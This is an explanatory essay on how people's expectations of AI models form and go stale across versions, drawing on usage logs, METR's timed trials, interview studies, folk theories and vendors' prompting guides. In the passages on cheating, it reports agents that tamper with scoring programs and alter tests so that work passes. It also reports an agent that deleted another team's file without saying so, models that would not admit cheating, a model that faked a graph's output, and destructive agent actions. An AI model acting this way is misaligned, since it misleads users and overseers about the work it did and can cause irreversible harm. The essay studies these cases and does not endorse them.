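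Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. So at least some users were paying attention. But the records don't show how many errors they missed, and a person who interrupts 9% of turns may be interrupting the wrong ones.

Users who approve each step manually may not be paying attention either. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but people who click "yes" that often may stop reading, and those who have stopped lose little by switching the prompts off. Anthropic has since made a mode without this manual review the default on several of its plans, so automatic approval on those plans no longer shows that a user has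 decided to trust Claude.

### Longer use and success

Anthropic (2026) examined whether experienced users also get better results by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with all other users. The comparison appears in the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The sample came from one week in February 2026, and Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

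The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrow type of request, such as financial analysis of a particular company. The difference fell to about 3 points, and was about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

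These controls don't account for successful users being more likely to stay. Suppose 100 people who succeed 80% of the time and 100 who succeed 60% of the time sign up together, so the average is 70%. After six months, 70 of the first group and 30 of the second are still using Claude. The average among those who remain is now 74%, although nobody has learned anything. Comparing people on the same tasks would not remove this difference, because both groups could be doing financial analysis. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and notes that early adopters may be more technical. Following the same people from their first week, including those who quit, would help.

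Claude's judgments could add to the difference. A clearly stated goal makes it easier to produce a good answer, but it also makes it easier to conclude from the transcript that the answer was good.

Still, the result is relevant to what happens when models change, because everyone in the longer-standing group had joined before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By February, they were doing no worse on average than newcomers, despite any habits they had formed with earlier versions. Either some of what they knew carried over, or they had time to relearn, or they were people who do well with any version.

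The longer-term users were also less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to finish, and more likely to refine the work with it over several exchanges. This does not necessarily contradict the rise in automatic approval, because the Economic Index comparison covers mostly general conversations and the autonomy study covers programming. A programmer can also let Claude run every command unsupervised and then challenge the result.

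People seem to match the model to the task to some extent. Paying users of Claude's chat service chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests some users may have noticed that Opus was better at technical work. Others may have been saving their usage allowance, which would lead to the same choice even if they had no opinion about what each model could do.

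### A trial in which practice did not correct a wrong belief

None of these records shows how a task would have gone without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested this, run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 programmers working on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

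The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025 and were paid $150 an hour.

To compare the times, the researchers estimated

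log T = α + β · A + δ · log F + noise

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and F is the programmer's forecast for doing the task without AI. Including F corrects for bad luck in the coin flips, which had given slightly harder tasks to the AI side. Without the correction, AI tasks took 34% longer. With it, they took 19% longer, which corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

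The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, this means they expected to need 46 minutes with it, later believed they had needed about 48, and actually needed 71. Experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how much difference the AI made.

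One reason practice didn't correct this is that people do each task only once. A programmer who finishes in 71 minutes with AI never finds out that the task would have taken 60 minutes by hand. The players in Bansal and colleagues' box game saw a score after every decision, and people using DALL-E saw each picture, but nothing in ordinary programming shows how much time a tool has saved. Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made it seem faster. Most of the programmers (69%) kept using Cursor after the trial, so they presumably found some benefit in it.

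The programmers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. If they had cared only about speed and had known when AI would slow them down, those tasks should have taken no longer than the others. The slowdown is therefore partly a failure of delegation, and Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among its likely causes. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and wrote the code without it. The programmers might have lost less time by using AI mainly on unfamiliar kinds of task. There was moderate evidence that it slowed them down more on kinds they already knew well, and several said it was most useful on unfamiliar ones.

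More practice with Cursor made no clear difference during the first 50 hours. The one programmer recorded as having more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. But a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, later reported over 100 hours of earlier practice. Including both programmers brings the estimated effect of AI beyond 50 hours to about zero. Two people are too few to show whether long experience helps, and 50 hours is not much by current standards. Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so they would reach 50 hours in less than three weeks.

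### Why the trial became hard to repeat

The 19% slowdown applies to early 2025 tools and to people who knew their projects extremely well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
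| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a saving, but both intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust them much, because people's expectations of AI had begun to affect who took part and what they worked on. More programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

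Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40, which reduces the total from 1,000 hours to 700, a saving of 30%. If the programmer leaves 20 of those 40 out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining 80 tasks is only 22.5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that programmers in early 2026 were likely getting more out of AI than a year before. This argument depends on people knowing which of their tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its participants were wrong about AI's average effect. They may still have been able to rank their tasks by how much AI helped, as they could by length, and a difference between two hours and 20 is unlikely to be entirely imagined.

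Task times have also become harder to measure. Some programmers start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so the hours they report for each are unreliable. METR is considering trials with set tasks, shorter and better-paid trials, and trials that assign each person to use AI on every task or on none. The last option would stop people from picking tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI.

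We can't tell from the trials how much time AI saves programmers now. The first trial does show that people with tens or hundreds of hours of practice can be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all. Someone who wants to find out would have to run a small version of METR's trial, in which they write down a forecast, flip a coin to decide whether to use the tool, and time the work.

### Trust in one model and the behavior of another

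Even a user who has measured one model carefully may have to start again with the next. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, or taking a shortcut that makes a task look done, such as tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

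Each model attempted each of 25 scenarios several times. For some of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model cheated. The last column gives the chance that a user who inspects five random runs would find at least one cheat, assuming that runs are independent and that the user recognizes every cheat.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of a cheat in five checks |
|---|---|---|
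| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% |

Someone who learned from GPT-6.2 Astra that agents hardly ever cheat, and then moved to Gemini 3.8 Flash, would quickly discover that this no longer held. A move to Gemini 4 Neon is riskier because the change is harder to notice. Cheating would be ten times as common as with Astra, but a user who checked five runs would find nothing wrong about two times out of three. Knowing the developer doesn't help much to predict how often a model cheats, since the rates for the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

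These figures are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they don't measure how often a model cheats in anyone's daily work. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. A model that cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8%. It would be useless to people whose work resembled those two scenarios but would seem honest to everyone else.

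To find out whether an agent cheated, it is safer to read the trace, the record of what it did and the reasoning it wrote down along the way, than to ask it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Cursor built a test, CursorBench, from the kind of vague requests that programmers make. One task consists of an error report followed by the single word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will challenge the user. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9%, and did so well on the ambiguous tasks that the team grew suspicious. Nate Schmidt, who runs the tests, thought the model was either very smart or cheating. The team read the traces of the hardest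 tasks and concluded that the solutions were real.

Schmidt also describes how experience with an older model nearly led him to misjudge a newer one. He had asked Claude Opus to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon, and the model had failed for at least 12 hours. When he gave Claude Fable 5 the same prompt, its first rocket went into low orbit and came back down, which looked like the same failure. But the transcript showed that the model had planned a test flight to collect data. It landed a rocket on the moon a few attempts later, after a couple of hours in total.

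This account comes from *Working at the frontier*, a customer story published by Anthropic, which makes and sells Claude. It doesn't say how many traces the team read or how they ruled out cheating, and Anthropic had little reason to publish a less flattering result. The story is better evidence for the Cursor team's method than for the model's ability. The team investigated an unexpectedly good score, whereas most people investigate only bad ones.

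### Handing over too much and too little

When a better model arrives, users can mistakenly hand over too much, or stop checking, because the new model seems so capable. They can also make the opposite mistake and keep doing work by hand because the old model couldn't do it.

To compare the costs, suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Writing a request for the model takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 15. If the check finds an error, the user does the task by hand after all. If nobody checks, each error later costs eight hours to put right. The old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 90%. The average number of minutes per task is then:

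| Way of working | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 60 |
| Delegate and check | 62 | 26 |
| Delegate without checking | 341 | 53 |

Working by hand was the best choice with the old model by a small margin, but with the new one it is best to delegate and check. A user who keeps working by hand spends 34 minutes more than necessary on each task, or about 57 hours over 100 tasks. One who delegates without checking loses 27 minutes a task, or 45 hours over 100 tasks. If a missed error took up less than three and a half hours of the user's time, it would be better not to check.

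The two mistakes are about equally bad in this example, but the user who doesn't check will eventually run into about ten errors and may learn from them.

Those errors can be far worse than a lost day. The website for *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Overeagerness was the most common complaint, appearing in 43% of the reports, and 17% described destructive actions. Most of the incidents did little or no lasting damage, but a language model rated 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did as it was told, so the reports don't show how often agents misbehave.

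Unsurprisingly, there is less direct evidence of people delegating too little, since this mistake leaves no record. Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that users give Claude Code less independence than it could handle. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without the jumps at new releases that we would expect if people had immediately adjusted to what each version could do. Anthropic takes this as a sign that, among other things, heavy users gradually came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work. But Claude Code was also improving, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were arriving. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

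At Cursor, Schmidt's team took up rewrites that everyone had wanted but that the team had shelved when nobody could justify spending weeks on them. The team needed a reason to look at them again.

Checking again what a model can do may not take long. In the example above, a user who tries the new model on a task they would normally do by hand, and checks the result, loses two minutes on average if the new model is no better than the old one, or about ten minutes over five trials. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will get at least four of the five right in 92% of cases, while one that succeeds 30% of the time will do so in only 3%. This supports developers' advice to begin with harder tasks, provided that the five tasks resemble the ones that follow, since people tend to generalize too far from a few answers. The trials also work only if the check catches cheating as well as honest mistakes.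 If an agent has altered the tests that its code has to pass, a user who just runs the tests will count the task as a success.

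## Interviews with developers and other regular users

Logs and timed trials show which tasks people hand over to a model, but not what they were thinking at the time. Interviewers can ask about that, and the answers show where people's expectations come from, although people don't always describe their own behavior accurately.

### Ten people and GPT-3

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people try to build a chatbot by writing plain-language instructions for GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. They wrote the instructions in BotDesigner, a tool that also let them test the instructions on different conversations.

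The participants tried out changes as ideas came to them and made little systematic progress. They tended to conclude from a single success that an instruction worked, and from a single failure that GPT-3 couldn't do what they wanted. They also addressed GPT-3 as they would a person. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, said in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that people were reluctant to repeat an instruction such as "be succinct" because it felt impolite, even after the researchers had told them that repetition helped.

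Writing to a model as if to a person hindered users of GPT-3, but Anthropic now recommends something close to it by telling users to think of Claude as a new employee. The researchers' advice to repeat instructions may be less useful now. Repetition helped with a model that often missed instructions, but a more responsive model might respond to it by cutting its answers too short.

Judging a prompt by a single try is still a mistake. Suppose a new wording raises a model's success rate from 60% to 80%, and a user tries each wording once. The new wording will look better only 32% of the time. The two will do equally well 56% of the time, and the old wording will look better 12% of the time. *Botender* (2025), which describes a tool for online communities that design their own bots, still lists judging prompts this way among the main difficulties for people without AI expertise, based partly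 on the 2023 study. These users often perfect a prompt for one situation and don't test it in others.

### Prompts that fit one model

Professional developers test their prompts more, but what they learn can be just as specific to one model. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 programmers who had built software around prompts, using models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama. Each 45-minute interview was about the last such prompt the programmer had written, and 17 of the 20 opened the prompt during the interview, so they didn't have to rely on memory alone. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the interviews. They labeled passages, grouped the labels, and kept recruiting people who might contradict the explanation so far.

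The developers learned by trial and error. They guessed from experience how the model would handle the task, wrote a prompt, looked at the output and formed a belief about what had gone wrong. Then they often added a rule to the prompt to fix it. For example, one developer asked the model to explain code in a way a sixth grader could understand. The explanations were too long, so the developer added to the prompt that sixth graders don't really like reading, and the explanations became shorter.

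Developers learned opposite things this way. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Both beliefs may have been right for the developers' own tasks and models, but neither is safe to assume for another task or model. Eleven developers said they weren't always confident in their idea of how the model behaved, and one called the work "a science of faith". When a prompt failed, six of them tried changes more or less at random.

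A finished prompt is therefore partly a list of corrections for one model's faults on one task, and it doesn't show which corrections are still necessary with a new model. One developer said of a minor version change, "That broke almost everything. We had to rewrite so many prompts." Another had written a program that looked for a particular pattern in the model's answers, and the program broke when another model formatted its answers differently. Three of the developers had trouble remembering their earlier prompts and their results, which makes it harder to work out why a prompt includes a particular rule.

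Even a quirk that lasts for several versions can disappear. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all left out the test functions when they worked on Rust code. A developer who had noticed this could reasonably have expected the same from the next version, but Opus 4.6 kept all 28 tests. Among Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, Haiku 3 kept all the tests written into Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

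### Developers who work with coding agents

In later studies, researchers asked developers about working with coding agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers planned the work before letting an agent write code and checked everything it produced. They considered agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones.

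*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers and collected their comments at two points in time. At both, they described checking the AI's work as a continuing part of the job, even once they knew the tool. Some had become careful after trusting it too much at first. One admitted being "overconfident in the output" when the assistant got some code templates completely wrong.

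Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied how the division of work has changed, starting with blog posts and other records by four well-known programmers, including Simon Willison, from before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These programmers let agents explore code, draft specifications and build prototypes, but decided on a program's overall design themselves. The researchers then surveyed a wider group of developers in 2026. The respondents still considered themselves responsible for the results, but gave agents a much larger part in the work. The researchers conclude that developers will have to redefine their role repeatedly.

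The bloggers and the survey respondents were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Some of the respondents' rules for dividing work with the agent were personal preferences with no technical reason. A developer who keeps a task out of preference may know that the agent could do it, and a better model wouldn't change the decision.

### How regular users live with failures

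In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) asked why people keep using a tool they don't trust. Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 36 graduate student workers at a large American university for an hour each. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT. The researchers labeled every transcript with an agreed set of themes, then looked for patterns across the interviews.

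The interviews describe a repeating cycle. A failure makes the user aware of a risk, and the user finds a way to reduce it, then a reason to accept the risk that remains. One student had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming so much that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. The student then spent two hours trying to get the model to perform an operation that took half an hour to learn from documentation and videos. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in, because the model had written a function that generated the expected result. The student now uses the model only as a last resort.

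Most of the others made smaller adjustments. Thirty-five of the 36 students mentioned made-up answers as a risk, and 31 checked what the model told them against other sources. Twenty-two had stopped using it for particular tasks but still used it for others. One of them stopped asking it to find research papers, because sorting out the fake ones took at least as long as searching by hand. The students justified their continued use mainly by saying that they kept the model to tedious or low-stakes tasks (33 students) or that it saved time (29).

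Viana and colleagues call the checking, rephrasing and rule-setting "invisible labor" because usage logs don't record most of it. A log may show one request for a summary but not the ten minutes the user spent comparing it with the original. Some of this work may be wasted when the model changes. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes posts by people who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. They said they had adapted to the model and built it into their working routines, and one called it "my partner in my creative business". People who posted in protest presumably minded the change more than most, so the posts don't show how common this loss was.

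Twenty of the graduate students switched between treating the model as a tool and treating it as a person. One called it "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities" but also thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. Viana and colleagues conclude that users don't have stable mental models, but this example supports a narrower claim. The student thought about the model in different ways but may have expected the same behavior from it each time, since they said that politeness made no difference to the answers.

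The researchers also argue that the students' use was coerced. Some students did feel they had no choice, but only 17 of the 36 justified their use by the demands of their institution or the job market, compared with 29 who said it saved time.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT partway through the interviews. The researchers could have compared what students said before and after, but they broke down their counts only by whether English was the student's first language.

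### Features that one product has and another lacks

Some user expectations are about the product built around a model rather than the model itself. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines 500 WildChat conversations about Python programming for mistaken expectations. WildChat's chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not open web pages, run programs, accept files, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

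The researchers began a list of likely misconceptions at a workshop with about 45 software engineering researchers, and later used it to identify 50 conversations in which the user plausibly had one. In 20 of these, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to have web access, for example by giving it the address of a dataset. In four, the user wanted the chatbot to run a program, and in three, the user wanted something other than text, such as a graph.

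These counts are rough, partly because someone who asks for the impossible may just be finding out what the chatbot can do. When three other members of the team labeled some of the conversations, their agreement with the original labels was only 0.43 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67.

The chatbot's answers could make a mistaken belief harder to correct. One user asked what 75% exponential equals. The chatbot replied with a short program and an output beginning 2.117, although it couldn't run programs. Since e to the power 0.75 is about 2.117, the user had good reason to think the program had run.

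Whether a belief of this kind is true depends on the product. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python programs in 2023, at first as an option for paying ChatGPT subscribers and later by default. A subscriber who had turned the option on could ask GPT-4 to run a program, but anyone who expected the same on WildChat's website was mistaken, even if GPT-4 was answering. Now that many assistants can search the web and run code, people can also underestimate them. For example, someone may copy a web page into the chat because an earlier assistant couldn't open it.

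One of the researchers knew of a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later to ask how it was going. An ordinary chatbot does nothing between messages, but some agents now keep working while the user is away.

Other misconceptions are about language models in general, so they are less likely to become true when the product changes. One is that uploading a file stops the model from making things up about the file's contents. Another is that a model's explanation of why it wrote a piece of code is reliable. Five of the developers Liang and colleagues interviewed asked models for such explanations, and some felt that these helped them understand the model.

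Users can't reliably settle such questions by asking the chatbot, because it may also misstate its own version or features. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products show on screen which features they have and which common ones they lack.

### How folk theories spread and last

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide what to do with it. Experts have them too, alongside their technical knowledge. In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. Another folk theory is that threats make models try harder. One developer in the study by Liang and colleagues spoke of having "bullied GPT" and had put a "very light threat" in a prompt. The developer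 warned the model that revealing certain information would get them both into trouble and cause "great career harm".

Many folk theories combine human motives with some knowledge of how the system works. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative chatbot behavior, found that participants knew models were statistical but still reasoned about them as if they had minds. Similarly, users who believe the December theory know that models learn from human writing and conclude that the models slow down before the holidays.

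People with different backgrounds interpret the same failure differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that people with a computer science background or a lot of practice treated nonsensical answers as errors and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting on its own and found this frightening.

The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed got advice from company guidebooks, courses, research papers, colleagues, blogs and social media posts by "everyday users". Six doubted that this advice had improved their prompts. One of them said recommended practices sometimes made little difference, but assumed the experts knew better.

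Users also keep seeing what looks like new evidence for a false theory by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, whatever the wording, and 1,000 people whose first attempt failed add a threat and try again. About 600 will succeed and may conclude that the threat worked. They are more likely to post about it than the 400 or so who failed again.

A post such as "ChatGPT works harder if you threaten it" gives no version number, so the advice still seems to apply after OpenAI has replaced the model several times. The explanation behind it, that models learned from people and people respond to threats, sounds equally true of every version. Once a threat is in an application's system prompt, developers have little reason to remove it, because it does no obvious harm and removing it means testing the application again. As long as it stays, they never see what a new model does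 without it. Interviews can't establish whether a threat works, because that requires measured tests on a particular version.

The belief that a model is getting worse spreads in a similar way, but it is harder to dismiss, because developers do change their models. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to classify the attitude of posts that mentioned only one AI system. Among posts about OpenAI's models, the negative share rose from 27% to 46%. It climbed steadily during the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

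Voters on Chatbot Arena apparently became harder to please, and the same change may have contributed to the rise in complaints on Reddit. But among posts about Anthropic's models, the negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. Rising standards can't explain both trends unless the products or the people posting also differed. Reddit users also choose when to post, so a rise in complaints doesn't show that the typical user had become less satisfied.

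### What people say and what they do

Interviews are weak evidence of how well people work with AI. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People may also hide things from an interviewer. Fifteen of the 36 graduate students told some people about their use of AI but not others, and one avoided discussing it even with their lab group. Ververs and colleagues preferred to study the four programmers' own writing because they hadn't written it for researchers. But bloggers choose what to publish, and the researchers had picked these four partly for their reputations.

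*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers said about security with what they did. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the interviews, developers often compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work they had to check. But none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant dangers. (Another passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out.) Only two found security problems that the task description hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code let any user change another user's profile.

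A developer could think of the AI as a junior colleague and still leave security out of the first prompt, since a senior engineer might plan to check the work afterwards. The stronger evidence against what the developers said is that the other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that had security flaws. Some may not have known enough to recognize the flaws. They may also have been less careful than usual because nobody was going to use the code. One developer was satisfied with the result but said it would not have been good enough in a real job.

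## What developers' prompting guides say has changed

Companies that build AI models publish prompting guides, which advise users on how to write requests for particular versions. A company can try far more prompts on a new model than most customers can, so its guide is a useful record of how that version interpreted prompts at the time of publication. But the company wants customers to upgrade, and it rarely publishes the tests behind its advice.

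The advice is easiest to believe when it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that prompts for Claude Fable 5 should work well without changes, but also lists 16 things that may need attention, including long silences, dense prose and unmarked copying from sources. Advice to shorten prompts saves customers money, since they pay by the amount of text. Advice to try the newest model on harder work deserves more suspicion because it earns the company more.

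Guides have also become more specific to individual models. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI removed its general prompting pages and added separate guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic still has a general guide, but when the guide names a model for a technique, it asks readers to treat the technique as measured on that model and to test it before using it on another.

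### From Claude 2.1 to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Legacy model guide*, written while Claude 3 was the newest family, advised Claude 2.1 users to give as much detail as possible and at least three examples. It told them to mark off the parts of a prompt with labels called XML tags and to put important instructions near the end, where Claude gave them more weight. Users could also write the first words of Claude's answer themselves, which stopped it from opening with small talk.

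That last technique, called prefilling, no longer works. Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's service has returned an error for requests that use it. This kind of change is the easiest to learn about because users see the error right away, whereas most outdated instructions still run but produce worse results.

By August 2025, Anthropic was telling users in its prompting guide that Claude 4 models followed instructions more precisely than earlier ones. Users who liked how older models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for that behavior. For example, Anthropic advised users who wanted a full-featured analytics dashboard to ask for as many relevant features as possible instead of just a dashboard. The guide also had a sample prompt to make Claude use several tools at once. By October, after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had added a second sample prompt to make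 Claude use tools one at a time, because the new model so readily started several operations together.

The usual problem with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was that they did too much. They overused tools when a prompt demanded them in capitals, and they tended to create extra files and add flexibility that nobody had requested. Anthropic advises users to reduce what it calls "anti-laziness prompting". Even a mild line such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" leads Opus 4.6 to use the tool too often. A user who had learned to ask Claude 4 to go beyond the basics could easily have made the problem worse by keeping that habit.

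Opus 4.7 interprets prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 did. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a summary of two Anthropic documents, warns that prompts that relied on Opus 4.6's more generous interpretation could start to fail. jc-aiwiki's *Claude prompting best practices*, a summary of the general guide as of 17 April 2026, also lists literalism among the changes in Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same trait in Opus 4.8, which works well with Opus 4.7 prompts. If a user tells Opus 4.8 how to format one section, it does not apply that format to the others.

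Following instructions more literally can make a better model look worse. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and a team tells the model to report only serious ones. The old model finds 60 and, following the instruction loosely, reports 45. The new model finds 80 but reports only the 28 it considers serious. The share of bugs reported falls from 45% to 28%, although the new model found more. Anthropic says this can happen with Opus 4.8 and calls it "likely a harness effect, not a capability regression". That explanation is convenient for the company, but users can test it by asking for every issue with a severity rating and filtering the list afterwards.

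Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises users to remove instructions. It says that skills (files of instructions that Claude loads for particular kinds of work) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. It also says that one short request for brevity works as well as a list of every kind of wordiness to avoid. Anthropic recommends starting with a harder task than users would have given an earlier model, because easy tasks don't show everything Fable 5 can do. This advice helps Anthropic sell more of an expensive model, but it would also help people who don't give the new model a task because an older one failed at it.

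Some old instructions cause problems that users could easily misread. Many prompts ask a model to show its reasoning in the answer. Fable 5 may decline such a request, and if the developer has set up a fallback, Opus 4.8 answers instead. A user who didn't know this would judge Fable 5 by an older model's work.

The newest change is small but follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the move from Fable 5.1 as mostly a matter of changing the model's name. But an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from thinking, which means writing out reasoning before its answer. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Thinking counts toward the limit a developer sets on the length of a response. Suppose the limit is 500 tokens (short pieces of text) and the answer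 takes 200. With that instruction, Fable 5.1 would usually fit easily, but Fable 5.2 might use all 500 tokens on thinking and stop before it starts the answer.

### Why Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt

Anthropic followed its own advice when it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the change caused "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The team had found that its instructions were constraining Claude too much. Some requests contained contradictory instructions, such as to leave documentation "as appropriate" and to add no comments.

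Comments are notes in a program for the people who read it. The old system prompt told Claude to write none by default and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to "write code that reads like the surrounding code", including how heavily that code is commented. The two rules give different results in some situations:

| Situation | Old rule: no comments by default | New rule: match the surrounding code |
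|---|---|---|
| Simple code in a file with few comments | No comment | No comment |
| Complex code in a file with detailed comments | One short line at most | A detailed comment |
| A model that often writes incorrect comments | Few incorrect comments | Incorrect comments wherever the file has many |

Anthropic knew that the old rule was sometimes wrong. It accepted this because older models' comments would otherwise have been incorrect in many cases.

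Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, interviewed Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu about the cut. Wu said that some of the old instructions were right about 90% of the time and wrong in the other 10%. A little arithmetic shows why such a rule can help one model and harm another. Let r be the share of cases in which the rule is right, p the share in which the model would be right without it, and c the share in which the model follows it. The success rate with the rule is

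c · r + (1 − c) · p

so the rule changes the success rate by c(r − p). It helps when the rule is right more often than the model's own judgment, and harms when it is right less often. With r at 90%, and invented figures for the models:

| Model | Right without the rule | Follows the rule | Right with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 70% | 81% |
| Better judgment, equally obedient | 97% | 70% | 92% |
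| Better judgment, fully obedient | 97% | 100% | 90% |

The rule raises the older model's score by 21 points and lowers the best model's by 7. Following the rule more closely increases the loss, because the model then applies it even when it is wrong. The formula assumes that the model follows the rule equally often whether the rule is right or wrong, so a model that followed it less often when it was wrong would lose less.

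The formula also counts every error equally. A rule that stops a model from deleting a customer's files once in a thousand tasks may be worth keeping even if it causes many badly placed comments. Shihipar allows for this by recommending that skills be kept loose "except in highly important areas".

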